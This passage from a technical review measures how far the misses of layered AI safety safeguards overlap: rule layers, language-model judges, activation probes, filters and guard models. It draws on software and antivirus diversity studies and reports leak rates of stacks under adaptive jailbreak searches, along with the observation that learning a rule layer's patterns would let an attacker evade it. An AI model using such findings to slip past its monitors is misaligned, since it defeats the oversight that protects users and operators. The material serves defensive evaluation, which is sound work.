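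Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs an engineer might need to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion. They assumed that the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and that no more than 10% of programs fail on any one input. The engineer would need five programs if failures were independent and 17 under their model. They had no data, so they chose these failure rates for illustration. The figure of 17 also doesn't carry over to AI stacks, where one catch is enough to stop an attack.

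### Different designs, different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee's model uses the same difficulties for every program. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately work in different ways, such as with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θA for method A and θB for method B. The formula has a covariance where the earlier one had a variance:

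joint failure rate = (average θA)·(average θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose layer A misses 1% of one half of the attacks and 39% of the other half, as before, while layer B misses 39% of the first half and 1% of the second. Each layer still misses 20% overall, but the joint miss rate is 0.39%, about a tenth of the 4% that independence predicts.

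For the same reason, a weak layer can be a better addition than a strong one. Suppose a new layer misses 90% of the attacks in layer A's easy half but only 30% of those in its hard half. It misses 60% of attacks overall, three times as many as A. Together, the two would leak 6.3% of attacks, less than the 7.6% from pairing A with a second layer that has the same strengths. But if the new layer missed 50% of A's hard attacks instead of 30%, the leak rate would be 10.2%. Littlewood and colleagues give the same warning about software, where a very different method may be so much worse that using the best method twice would be better.

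Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between methods in one experiment's data and a negative one in another's, but Littlewood and colleagues describe the negative case as contrived. They still expect some benefit from mixing methods of equal quality even when the covariance is positive, because different methods are unlikely to have exactly the same difficulties.

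### Shared models, inputs and infrastructure

Layers can also miss the same attacks because they share training data or depend on the same model. Classifiers trained on overlapping data often make similar errors. Most of the safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* share no training data, but they all protect the same model, and some calculate their scores from its word probabilities or internal activations. The model's safety behaviour depends heavily on the first few words of its response, so an input that disrupts this behaviour may also mislead the safeguards that use those probabilities or activations. The paper treats this as a hypothesis, since the same overlap could occur if some attacks are harder for every layer to detect.

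Layers that receive the same limited information will miss the same attacks, regardless of who built them. In the insurance example, two input classifiers from different companies would both miss the poisoned claim note, and a rule layer and a judge would both have to assess the proposed edit without seeing the note.

Layers can also fail together because they share infrastructure. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of alarms, cameras and digital locks that all depend on one power supply. In an AI stack, two judges might query the same model provider. An outage there would disable both, and attacks would get through if the software treated a missing verdict as approval.

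An attacker can make any of these problems worse by looking for them. Suppose the attacker in the example with easy and hard attacks learns to tell them apart and sends only hard ones. Each layer now misses 39% of attacks, and the joint miss rate is 15.2%, twice what the tester measured. φ falls to zero because all the attacks are now equally difficult. A low φ is therefore not evidence of a low leak rate, and a φ measured on one set of attacks may not apply to another.

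*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* cites earlier research on combined classifiers, which found that an attacker who exploits a property they all share can defeat the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one. OscarD argues that a sufficiently capable attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, a state with access to unknown software flaws could defeat any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs, so a defender with a limited budget might do better to build one very strong layer. The post has no measurements to support this argument.

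### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often account for common causes with a single number called the beta factor. Yang describes it as the probability that a common cause behind one component's failure also takes out the others. Suppose each layer misses a share p of attacks. A share β of those misses comes from a cause that makes every layer fail at once, and the rest are independent. The leak rate for n layers is then approximately:

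leak rate = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)ⁿ

The leak rate never falls below β·p, no matter how many layers the operator adds. This describes a shared power supply reasonably well, since an outage disables everything connected to it.

The beta factor is a poor description of how attacks vary in difficulty. In the example with easy and hard attacks, a beta factor of about 0.28 gives the correct leak rate of 7.6% for two layers. The table compares the predictions for more layers of the same kind.

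| Number of layers | Independence prediction | Beta factor | Actual leak rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.5% | 0.45% |

In the example, a third layer stops about 60% of the attacks that get past the first two, because each new layer has a 61% chance of catching a hard attack. The beta factor is too pessimistic, since it implies that a third layer is hardly worth adding. The independence prediction is too optimistic, by a factor of 14 for five layers. To tell which description is right, a tester has to run at least three layers on the same attacks.

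The beta factor also doesn't show which attacks cause the shared failures. It can't be negative, so it can't describe layers that fail together less often than independent layers would. Yang adds that it doesn't show how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to.

### Independently written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the independence assumption on 27 programs that students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They used a different 200 for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the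 same errors from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a carefully tested reference program. The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs.

If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times in the million. This happened 1,255 times. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

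In their published counts of joint failures between programs from the two universities, overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. Independence predicts 0.3 joint failures for this pair. Its φ is 0.59, the highest possible for these two failure rates. The same Irvine program and another Virginia program failed together 325 times. Their φ is only 0.22, about the same as in the example with easy and hard attacks, but because both programs are so reliable, they failed together 150 times as often as independence predicts. By contrast, the least reliable program in the experiment and one from the other university failed together 15 times, close to the predicted 11.

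Difficulty plausibly explains at least some of this. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

However, programs with the same fault didn't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. A tester who found the same weakness in two AI layers would need to check how often it made them miss the same attacks.

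The experiment covered one problem, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say they don't know whether the result extends to other applications.

### Combined antivirus engines

Antivirus engines are a closer comparison for AI layers, because separate companies build them to detect the same attacks. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studied 1,599 malware samples that decoy computers collected between February and August 2008. VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, ran 32 engines on the samples every day for up to 30 days. The study counted each sample on each day as a separate test, for up to 47,970 tests per engine. It then excluded six engines that missed more than 10% of their tests, so that poor products wouldn't exaggerate the benefit of combining engines.

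None of the remaining 26 engines detected everything on its own, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did, and so did 1,353 of the 2,600 groups of three. This is partly because the best engines missed so few tests. The top engine missed only about 13, so it would detect everything when paired with any engine that detected those 13.

The data also contain strong evidence that the engines' misses overlap. On at least one test, 14 engines missed the same sample on the same day. If all 26 engines had each missed 10% of tests independently, this would happen in fewer than one in 200 studies of this size, and most of the engines actually missed less than 1%. An organisation that chose its engines at random would have needed 15 to be certain of detecting every sample.

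Some samples were harder than others, but the engines differed considerably in which ones they missed. Even among the 160 samples that engines missed most often, one engine might take weeks to detect a sample that another detected immediately. An organisation with several engines is exposed only until the fastest vendor responds. Bishop and colleagues point out that VirusTotal passes the samples it receives to all the vendors. This improves detection, but it means that the vendors share some of their data. The number of distinct threats may be well below 1,599, since some malware changes its own code each time it spreads and each version counts as a new sample.

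Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the study with 922 samples from August 2012 and 42 engines, and reached similar conclusions. The three best engines missed about one test in 20,000, but again no engine detected everything. The team excluded seven engines that missed more than 10%, including one that missed 96%.

Some engines in the later study stopped detecting malware they had previously caught, including one that did so for 139 of the 922 samples. The team suggests that vendors may have deleted signatures that caused false alarms or merged signatures to make scanning faster. An overlap measured before such an update may not hold afterwards. Both studies tested only the signature-matching part of each product, and neither could measure false alarms because every file was malware.

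In the drive-by download test by Boggs and colleagues, three of the 36 clusters got past both the best antivirus product and the best domain-reputation service. Given their separate scores, we would expect 2.7 joint misses if the two missed clusters independently, so the measured correlation (φ) is only 0.04. Low overlap is plausible because one product examines files and the other examines web addresses. But this is a rough check, and with only 36 clusters, the true correlation could easily be 0.3.

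### What a second layer still adds

Positive overlap reduces the benefit of a second layer but doesn't necessarily remove it. Adding layer B behind layer A stops a further p1 × (1 − q2) of all attacks, where q2 is B's in-place miss rate. This is above zero whenever B catches anything that A misses. In the example with easy and hard attacks, the second layer cuts the leak rate from 20% to 7.6%, a drop of 12.4 percentage points. The drop would be 16 points if the two layers missed attacks independently.

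In the software experiments, combining programs also helped despite the overlap. Littlewood and colleagues report that Knight and Leveson combined their 27 programs into every possible group of three and calculated how often a majority vote would fail. On average, the groups failed about a tenth as often as the single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. In another experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe, adding a second program prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused alone.

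Adding a particular program can still have no benefit. The Irvine program that failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed would add nothing to the Virginia program. But adding the Virginia program to the Irvine one would cut the failures from 936 to 323, provided that one correct program was enough.

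## How far do the misses of AI safety layers overlap on the same inputs?

In a 2026 preprint, Yang ran one rule layer and four judges on the same 1,119 test actions of the kind that AI agents propose. Of these, 560 are dangerous and a gate should block them. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, so the results don't show how well the stack would work against an attacker who had studied it.

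The judges are chat models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic's Claude family (a Haiku, a Sonnet and an Opus). Each judge received the proposed action, rated it for five kinds of risk and answered allow, warn, block or review. Yang hid the human-written description of each test case from the judges, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer. When a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, could read the descriptions, its misses on one collection of 87 dangerous actions fell from five to zero.

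The rule layer alone missed 13.4% of actions, and the Opus judge alone missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4%, or about eight actions. They both missed seven, or 1.3%. The Haiku judge also missed 10.5%. If the two judges' misses were independent, both would miss 1.1%, or about six actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2%.

Opus missed 59 actions. The rule layer caught 52 of those and Haiku caught only 30, even though Haiku has the higher catch rate on its own. The correlation (φ) between misses is about 0.43 for Opus and Haiku, and about −0.02 for Opus and the rule layer.

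### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of attacks, their joint miss rate is gⁿ. Yang takes g to be the geometric mean of the layers' solo miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product) and works out which n would give the joint miss rate actually measured:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

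Yang calls n the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n is 1.32. For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so n is 2.06. This n is slightly above 2 because the rule layer and Opus missed seven actions together instead of the predicted eight.

The lowest possible value of n depends on the solo miss rates. When two layers overlap completely, their joint miss rate equals the lower of the two solo rates, and n is ln(lower rate) / ln(g). This floor is 1 if the rates are equal and rises as they diverge. For the rule layer and Opus it is 1.06. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. When the list is paired with a judge, n is 1.91 to 1.97, but the floor for these pairs is 1.83 to 1.88, so the high values don't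 show that the layers are nearly independent.

The table gives the results under Yang's strict definition, which counts an escalation to a human as a miss.

| Layers combined | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor | Dangerous actions that all of them missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges (six pairs) | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 27 to 53 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 7 to 14 |
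| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

The rule layer with any one judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairs that included the OpenAI judge scored 1.34 to 1.44, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models, but nobody had recorded the OpenAI model's version or prompt. Yang had full records for the DeepSeek judge, and its pairs with the other four judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as pairs of Claude models.

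Judges' misses overlap partly because some actions are harder to catch than others. To estimate this effect, Yang rated each action's difficulty by how many layers, other than the two judges being compared, had missed it. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other layers Yang used for the rating and how escalations were counted. Yang also tested whether joint misses were more common on disguised commands, such as encoded ones. Among actions of similar difficulty, they were less common on disguised commands than on plain ones. The cause of the remaining overlap is unknown.

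### Improvements that add nothing to the stack

Under the strict definition, the rule layer's solo miss rate is 13.9%, similar to the average judge's 13.3%. Yang took each set of three judges, found the dangerous actions that all three missed, and counted how many of those the rule layer and the remaining judge would each catch. Across the four sets, the rule layer caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22.

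The 86 includes repeats, because an action that all four judges miss appears in all four sets. Yang's counts imply that 41 different actions got past at least three of the four judges and that the rule layer caught 35 of them. The advantage is still large. (It shrinks to 31 catches against 21 if escalations count as catches.)

Yang then added a pack of extra rules for cloud services. The pack cut the rule layer's miss rate on its own from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the layer still added the same 86 catches. Nearly all the actions that the pack newly caught came from one collection, and all four judges already caught those. By contrast, the crude list of 50 patterns added nine catches despite missing 85.7% of the actions on its own.

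The pack even made the rule layer look less independent. In the collection where the pack had most of its effect, the rule layer's misses fell from 46 of 87 to 29, counting escalations as catches, but the rule layer and the Sonnet judge still both missed the same three actions. Independence predicts fewer joint misses when the rule layer misses less, so those three exceeded the prediction by more, and φ rose from 0.18 to 0.27. The pack made no difference to what got through, but an operator who judged it by φ would think it had made the stack worse.

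### How independent is the rule layer?

Yang found no evidence that the rule layer and the judges tend to miss the same inputs, but doesn't claim to have shown that their misses are independent. Seven joint misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate of the rule layer and Opus runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly double what independence predicts.

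Yang also tested directly for independence, using limits set after the main analysis but before this test. For each pair, Yang compared the odds that the judge misses an action when the rule layer misses it with the odds when the rule layer catches it. The ratio of these odds is 1 if the misses are independent. To pass, a pair's 90% interval had to lie entirely between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four did. The interval was 0.37 to 1.79 for Opus and 0.31 to 10.02 for the OpenAI judge, which had few misses. All four pairs passed a looser test that only required φ to be below 0.3, but so did two judges whose misses clearly overlapped, so Yang rejected that test as evidence of independence.

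The near-zero correlation also depends on mixing different kinds of action. The 560 dangerous actions come from three collections, one of which covers cloud services and software pipelines, which the rule layer's patterns don't target. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in that collection (52.9%), out of 75 misses in total, while Opus missed only one of the 87. Pooling the collections therefore makes the two layers appear less likely than chance to miss the same actions, with an odds ratio of 0.86. When Yang compared actions only within the same collection, the ratio rose to 2.18. It was above 1 for all four judges, although none of these results was statistically significant.

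This resembles the case that Littlewood and Miller described for software, in which two methods have difficulty with different inputs. The misses of the rule layer and the judges may overlap somewhat within each kind of work, but the two are strong on different kinds of work, which offsets this overlap in the total. An operator whose agents do only one kind of work wouldn't get the same benefit. In the largest collection alone, the rule layer and one judge scored 1.66 to 1.82 under the strict definition, above the 1.24 to 1.46 for two judges, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped.

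The rule layer's misses overlapped more with the judges' misses on test cases from another team. Yang ran the rule layer and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell commands from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. Every layer missed most of them. The rule layer missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407 each. To compare results with different floors, Yang uses a scale on which 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. Pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49 on RedCode-Exec, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. After Yang adjusted for difficulty, two of the three pairs that included the rule layer had no detectable overlap left.

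Yang also developed AgentTrust, the source of both the rule layer and all three original collections, so RedCode-Exec is an important check. It supports the ranking of the pairs more strongly than the claim that a rule layer and a judge are worth two full layers. An attacker who learned the rule layer's patterns could write commands that match none of them, so the layer could miss more attacks than it did on any of these test sets.

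### Language models make similar mistakes

Research on other tasks also finds that language models from different companies tend to make errors on the same inputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct for each pair. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

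Kohli expresses this as a number of effective votes. For k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

For the nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. More judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, versus 71.8% for the best single model. By a rougher estimate, the answers of ten people were equivalent to four to six effective votes, so the task doesn't force everyone into the same mistakes.

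Effective votes describe a panel that votes, but a stack needs only one layer to catch an attack, so the relevant figure is how often every layer misses. In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By Yang's formula, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers.

Kohli found little benefit from mixing model families. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46. Family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. The correlation in that study was 0.53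 within families and 0.34 between them, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

Difficulty may explain more of this overlap than Kohli's test suggests. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each model's errors within the groups. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way accounts for only a small part of the 0.39. But some pairs may be easy for people and hard for language models, and this grouping wouldn't separate them from pairs that are easy for both.

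Better models seem to share more of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the team accounted for whether they came from the same company. The 60% figure can't be converted into a joint miss rate, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Two layers that both miss an attack have made the same mistake by definition, so the important measure is how often both miss.

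In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that avoids part of this problem. It subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy from the two models' actual agreement, then divides the difference by its largest possible value. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the rise.

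Goel and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge that checks an agent's actions might be too lenient in the same way if the two run on similar models, but the experiment, which used exam questions, didn't test this.

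The most recent measurements are in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a September 2026 preprint. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked the current models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which response was better in each of 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs about safety, where the models were less accurate, the correlation was 0.60.

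Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. They conclude that mixing the two kinds provides more independent evidence. The low correlation is less useful for a stack than it sounds, though, because the small models were wrong on about 34% of the pairs and the leading models on about 11%. At a correlation of 0.07, a small model would be right on roughly 57% of the pairs that a leading model gets wrong, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A coin flip is also uncorrelated with any judge, but adding one to a stack would block half of all harmless requests.

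None of these experiments tested models on catching attacks, so their correlations can't be used to calculate a stack's leak rate. But the experiments make Yang's finding about judges more believable, since it matches results from other tasks, teams and models.

### Pairs that complement each other

If language-model judges tend to miss the same attacks, an operator might do better with layers that detect attacks in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests this on safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models. One safeguard is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations while it processes a conversation. The others are separate classifiers, which are language models that read the text. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifiers' scores than those classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining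 the probe with one small separate classifier worked better than a combination of separate classifiers that used more compute.

This is good evidence for combining safeguards that use different mechanisms, but it doesn't give a joint miss rate. The correlation is between scores, which can differ even on attacks that both safeguards catch. The combined system also averages the two scores before deciding, so a clear-cut probe score can outweigh a borderline classifier score. That can't happen when two separate layers each apply a fixed cut-off.

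The October 2026 preprint *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* is less favourable to monitors that read activations. The study set a probe's cut-off on ordinary harmless prompts to give about as many false alarms as the model's own refusals. The probe then flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the model had answered. This figure may overstate how well the probe complements refusal, because disguised harmless prompts can also set off such monitors. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, a monitor called Latent Guard let through 38% of disguised harmful prompts and flagged 56% of disguised harmless ones.

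When false alarms were matched on disguised harmless prompts, the monitors caught no more harmful prompts than the model refused. This doesn't prove that the monitors are redundant, because two layers with the same catch rate could still catch different prompts. But it does mean that a tester who sets the cut-off on easy harmless prompts can mistake a layer that flags anything unusual for one that catches what another layer misses.

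The strongest claim that layers complement each other comes from *Defense Complementarity*, part of the documentation for the Vauban software toolkit. It compares SIC, which detects and rewrites suspicious input, with CAST, which monitors the model's activations and steers them when they cross a threshold. CAST blocked 24 of 34 attacks, SIC blocked eight, and together they blocked 30. Both missed the same four attacks, whereas between seven and eight shared misses would be expected if the defences missed attacks independently. The documentation gives a correlation of −0.52 (the counts imply about −0.56).

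Two unrelated defences with these catch rates would overlap this little in their catches by chance only about once in 300 tests. But that calculation treats the 34 attacks as unrelated, and they are variations on one type of attack against a single small model. The documentation explains the small overlap by saying that CAST misses only attacks placed in the middle of a prompt and SIC misses only those at the beginning or end. If so, no attack could get past both, but four did in the documentation's own data.

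The table compares this pair with Yang's pairs and with the Karne pair discussed earlier, in which the model's own refusals act as one layer. The last column applies Yang's formula to all four pairs.

| Pair | Attacks | Joint misses predicted by independence | Joint misses measured | Multiplication-equivalent layers (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus judges (Yang) | 560 | 6 | 29 | 1.32 (1.00) |
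| Gemma's refusals and Llama Guard 3 (Karne) | 647 | 16 | 46 | 1.44 (1.20) |
| Rule layer and Opus judge (Yang) | 560 | 8 | 7 | 2.06 (1.06) |
| CAST and SIC (Vauban) | 34 | 8 | 4 | 2.87 (1.64) |

The two pairs with strong overlap have 29 and 46 joint misses, far more than predicted. The two pairs whose layers seem to complement each other have only seven and four, so a few different results would change that conclusion. Overlap is generally easier to show than its absence, because layers that complement each other leave few joint misses to count.

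Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of attacks, and a tester wants to show that their joint miss rate is less than twice the predicted 1%. Even if the result matches the prediction exactly, the tester needs about 800 attacks before the 95% interval excludes 2%. If each layer misses only 1%, the same test takes about 80,000 attacks.

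## Do separate layer scores predict how the whole stack performs under attack?

Yang and Karne gave every layer the same fixed list of attacks. A real attacker rewrites an attempt that fails, and wording that gets past one layer may not get past another. Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed, of King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals, used attacks that adapt to test seven layers, first one at a time and then assembled into a stack. They reported the results in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an August 2026 preprint that they later revised.

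The researchers mainly protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They repeated the work on Llama 2 7B, which is the same size and from the same year but refuses far more. The attacks targeted 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. A behaviour is what the attacker wants from the model, such as help with a particular crime, and a prompt is the wording used to ask for it. For each layer, an automated search optimised a prompt for every behaviour against that layer and the model behind it. Three repeats gave 300 attempts per layer.

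An attempt counted as a leak only if an automated grader, which made some errors, judged the model's answer harmful. The table shows the leak rates on Vicuna with each layer running alone.

| Layer | How it works | Main attack | Alternative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that push the model towards refusing | 75% | 7% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's activations at an early stage of processing | 75% | 21% |
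| Anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with odd-looking text | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | Reads the activations halfway through processing | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation vote | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate language model to classify prompts and answers | 3% | 19% |

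Under the main attack, only the guard model and the perturbation vote made a measurable difference. The two probes and the two filters blocked none of the optimised prompts, although the middle probe blocked 89% of the same requests when they were worded plainly.

The alternative attack tried about 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the main one, and most of its leak rates are lower, as expected. But the guard model's leak rate rose from 3% to 19%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the attempts still failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no layer, so the guard reduced the leaks only from 67 to 58 out of 300. This comparison may slightly understate the guard's effect, because in the main experiment the searches against each layer had more time than the search against the bare model. The refusal prompt changed just as much in the other direction, from useless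 under the main attack to the lowest leak rate under the alternative one. A tester who had tried only one of these attacks would have picked the wrong layer for the other.

### Behaviours, prompts and the assembled stack

Suppose an attacker wants 100 behaviours from a model protected by layer A or layer B. The attacker gets 60 of them when only A is in place, and the same 60 with different wording when only B is. Each layer might still block every prompt written for the other, so that none of these prompts gets past both. But an attacker who faces both layers at once might find new wording that works for 30 of the behaviours.

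The scores for this pair are 60, 0 and 30, and nobody could calculate any of them from the other two. Alotaibi and Ahmed measure all three quantities:

- Behaviour overlap is how often the same behaviours get past two layers when the attacker targets each layer separately.
- Prompt overlap is how often two layers fail on the same prompt.
- The assembled leak rate is what an attacker achieves against the whole stack.

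The formula that connects φ to the joint miss rate requires prompt overlap. Yang and Karne also measured prompt overlap, but on prompts not adapted to the layers.

The assembled leak rate can also be higher than the behaviour overlap, because these searches depend partly on luck. If the search against A happens to fail on a behaviour, that behaviour doesn't count towards the overlap, but an attacker who later targets the whole stack may still succeed on it.

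Alotaibi and Ahmed confused two of these quantities in an earlier version of their work. They measured behaviour overlap but described it as layers failing on the same inputs. They also let separate searches use the same random numbers, which could make two layers that did nothing appear to fail on almost exactly the same behaviours. They corrected both mistakes in the revised version.

### Running the attack with no layers

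The φ for behaviour overlap ranges from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs of layers that don't include the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. This looks like strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared three runs of the attack with no layer present. The attacker got largely the same behaviours in any two of these runs, with an average φ of 0.62. No layer could have caused this overlap. Some behaviours are easier to get from Vicuna than others, with or without layers around it.

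Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.62, by at most 0.026. That difference means very little, because the three comparisons between runs without layers ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The experiment therefore found no pair whose failures overlapped more than those of two attacks on an unprotected model.

The control needs several repeats. After two runs, no pair was above it, but after the third, five were. On Llama 2, the three estimates for the control were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which are too far apart to use for comparison.

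Difficulty accounts for most of the overlap on Vicuna. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour got through with no layer present, the average φ fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The same adjustment lowered it by 48% under the alternative attack and 34% on Llama 2, so how much of the overlap difficulty explains depends on the attack and the model.

Overlap caused by difficulty comes from the behaviours and the model, so an operator can't expect to remove it by swapping one of these layers for another. The operator also can't use φ from separate attacks to decide which layers complement each other.

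### Layers that did nothing

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 optimised prompts, 100 from the search against each layer and 100 from the search with no layer. They sent all 800 to every layer and to the unprotected model, but ran this test only once.

| Layer | Prompts blocked (of 800) | Leak rate | φ with the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
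| Early probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Anomaly filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Middle probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| Perturbation vote | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |

The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote change how the model answers but never block a prompt, so their zeros don't mean they had no effect.

The φ between the likelihood filter and the early probe was also 1.00, but neither layer blocked anything, as the last column shows. Both passed on the model's own answers, so the φ compares those answers with themselves. A tester who saw only the φ would wrongly conclude that the two layers have identical blind spots. Four of the seven layers changed almost nothing about what happened to the attack prompts.

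For most pairs, the φ between two layers was nearly equal to the lower of their two values in the last column. The pair scores therefore added little information beyond which layers were active. Yang's measurements avoid this particular problem because Yang scored each layer's verdict on an action, without a model's answer in between.

A layer can also block many prompts without adding much protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with the unprotected model was 0.97, so nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.52 because it stopped many prompts that would have succeeded. Karne found the same problem with monitors that mostly flag what the model already refuses.

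### Attacking the assembled stack

A tester who has only separate results for each layer can try to predict the stack's leak rate by counting the behaviours that got past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed made this prediction for six stacks around Vicuna and then attacked each assembled stack directly.

| Stack | Predicted from separate runs | Assembled test | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
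| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The full stack leaked seven times in 300 attempts, compared with a predicted five and the guard model's nine, but these counts are too small to tell apart. The full stack also refused most of the harmless requests in the benchmark. In each of the other five rows, the assembled stack leaked more than predicted, by a statistically significant seven to ten percentage points.

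Assuming that the layers are independent would have given a much worse prediction. Multiplying the six solo leak rates gives 14%, but the stack actually leaked 57%. The main reason is that each solo rate already reflects the attacks that failed because of the model. Six layers that did nothing would each have a leak rate of 74%, and multiplying those rates would predict 16% for the stack. Anyone who wants to multiply the rates has to separate the attacks each layer stopped from those the model would have refused anyway.

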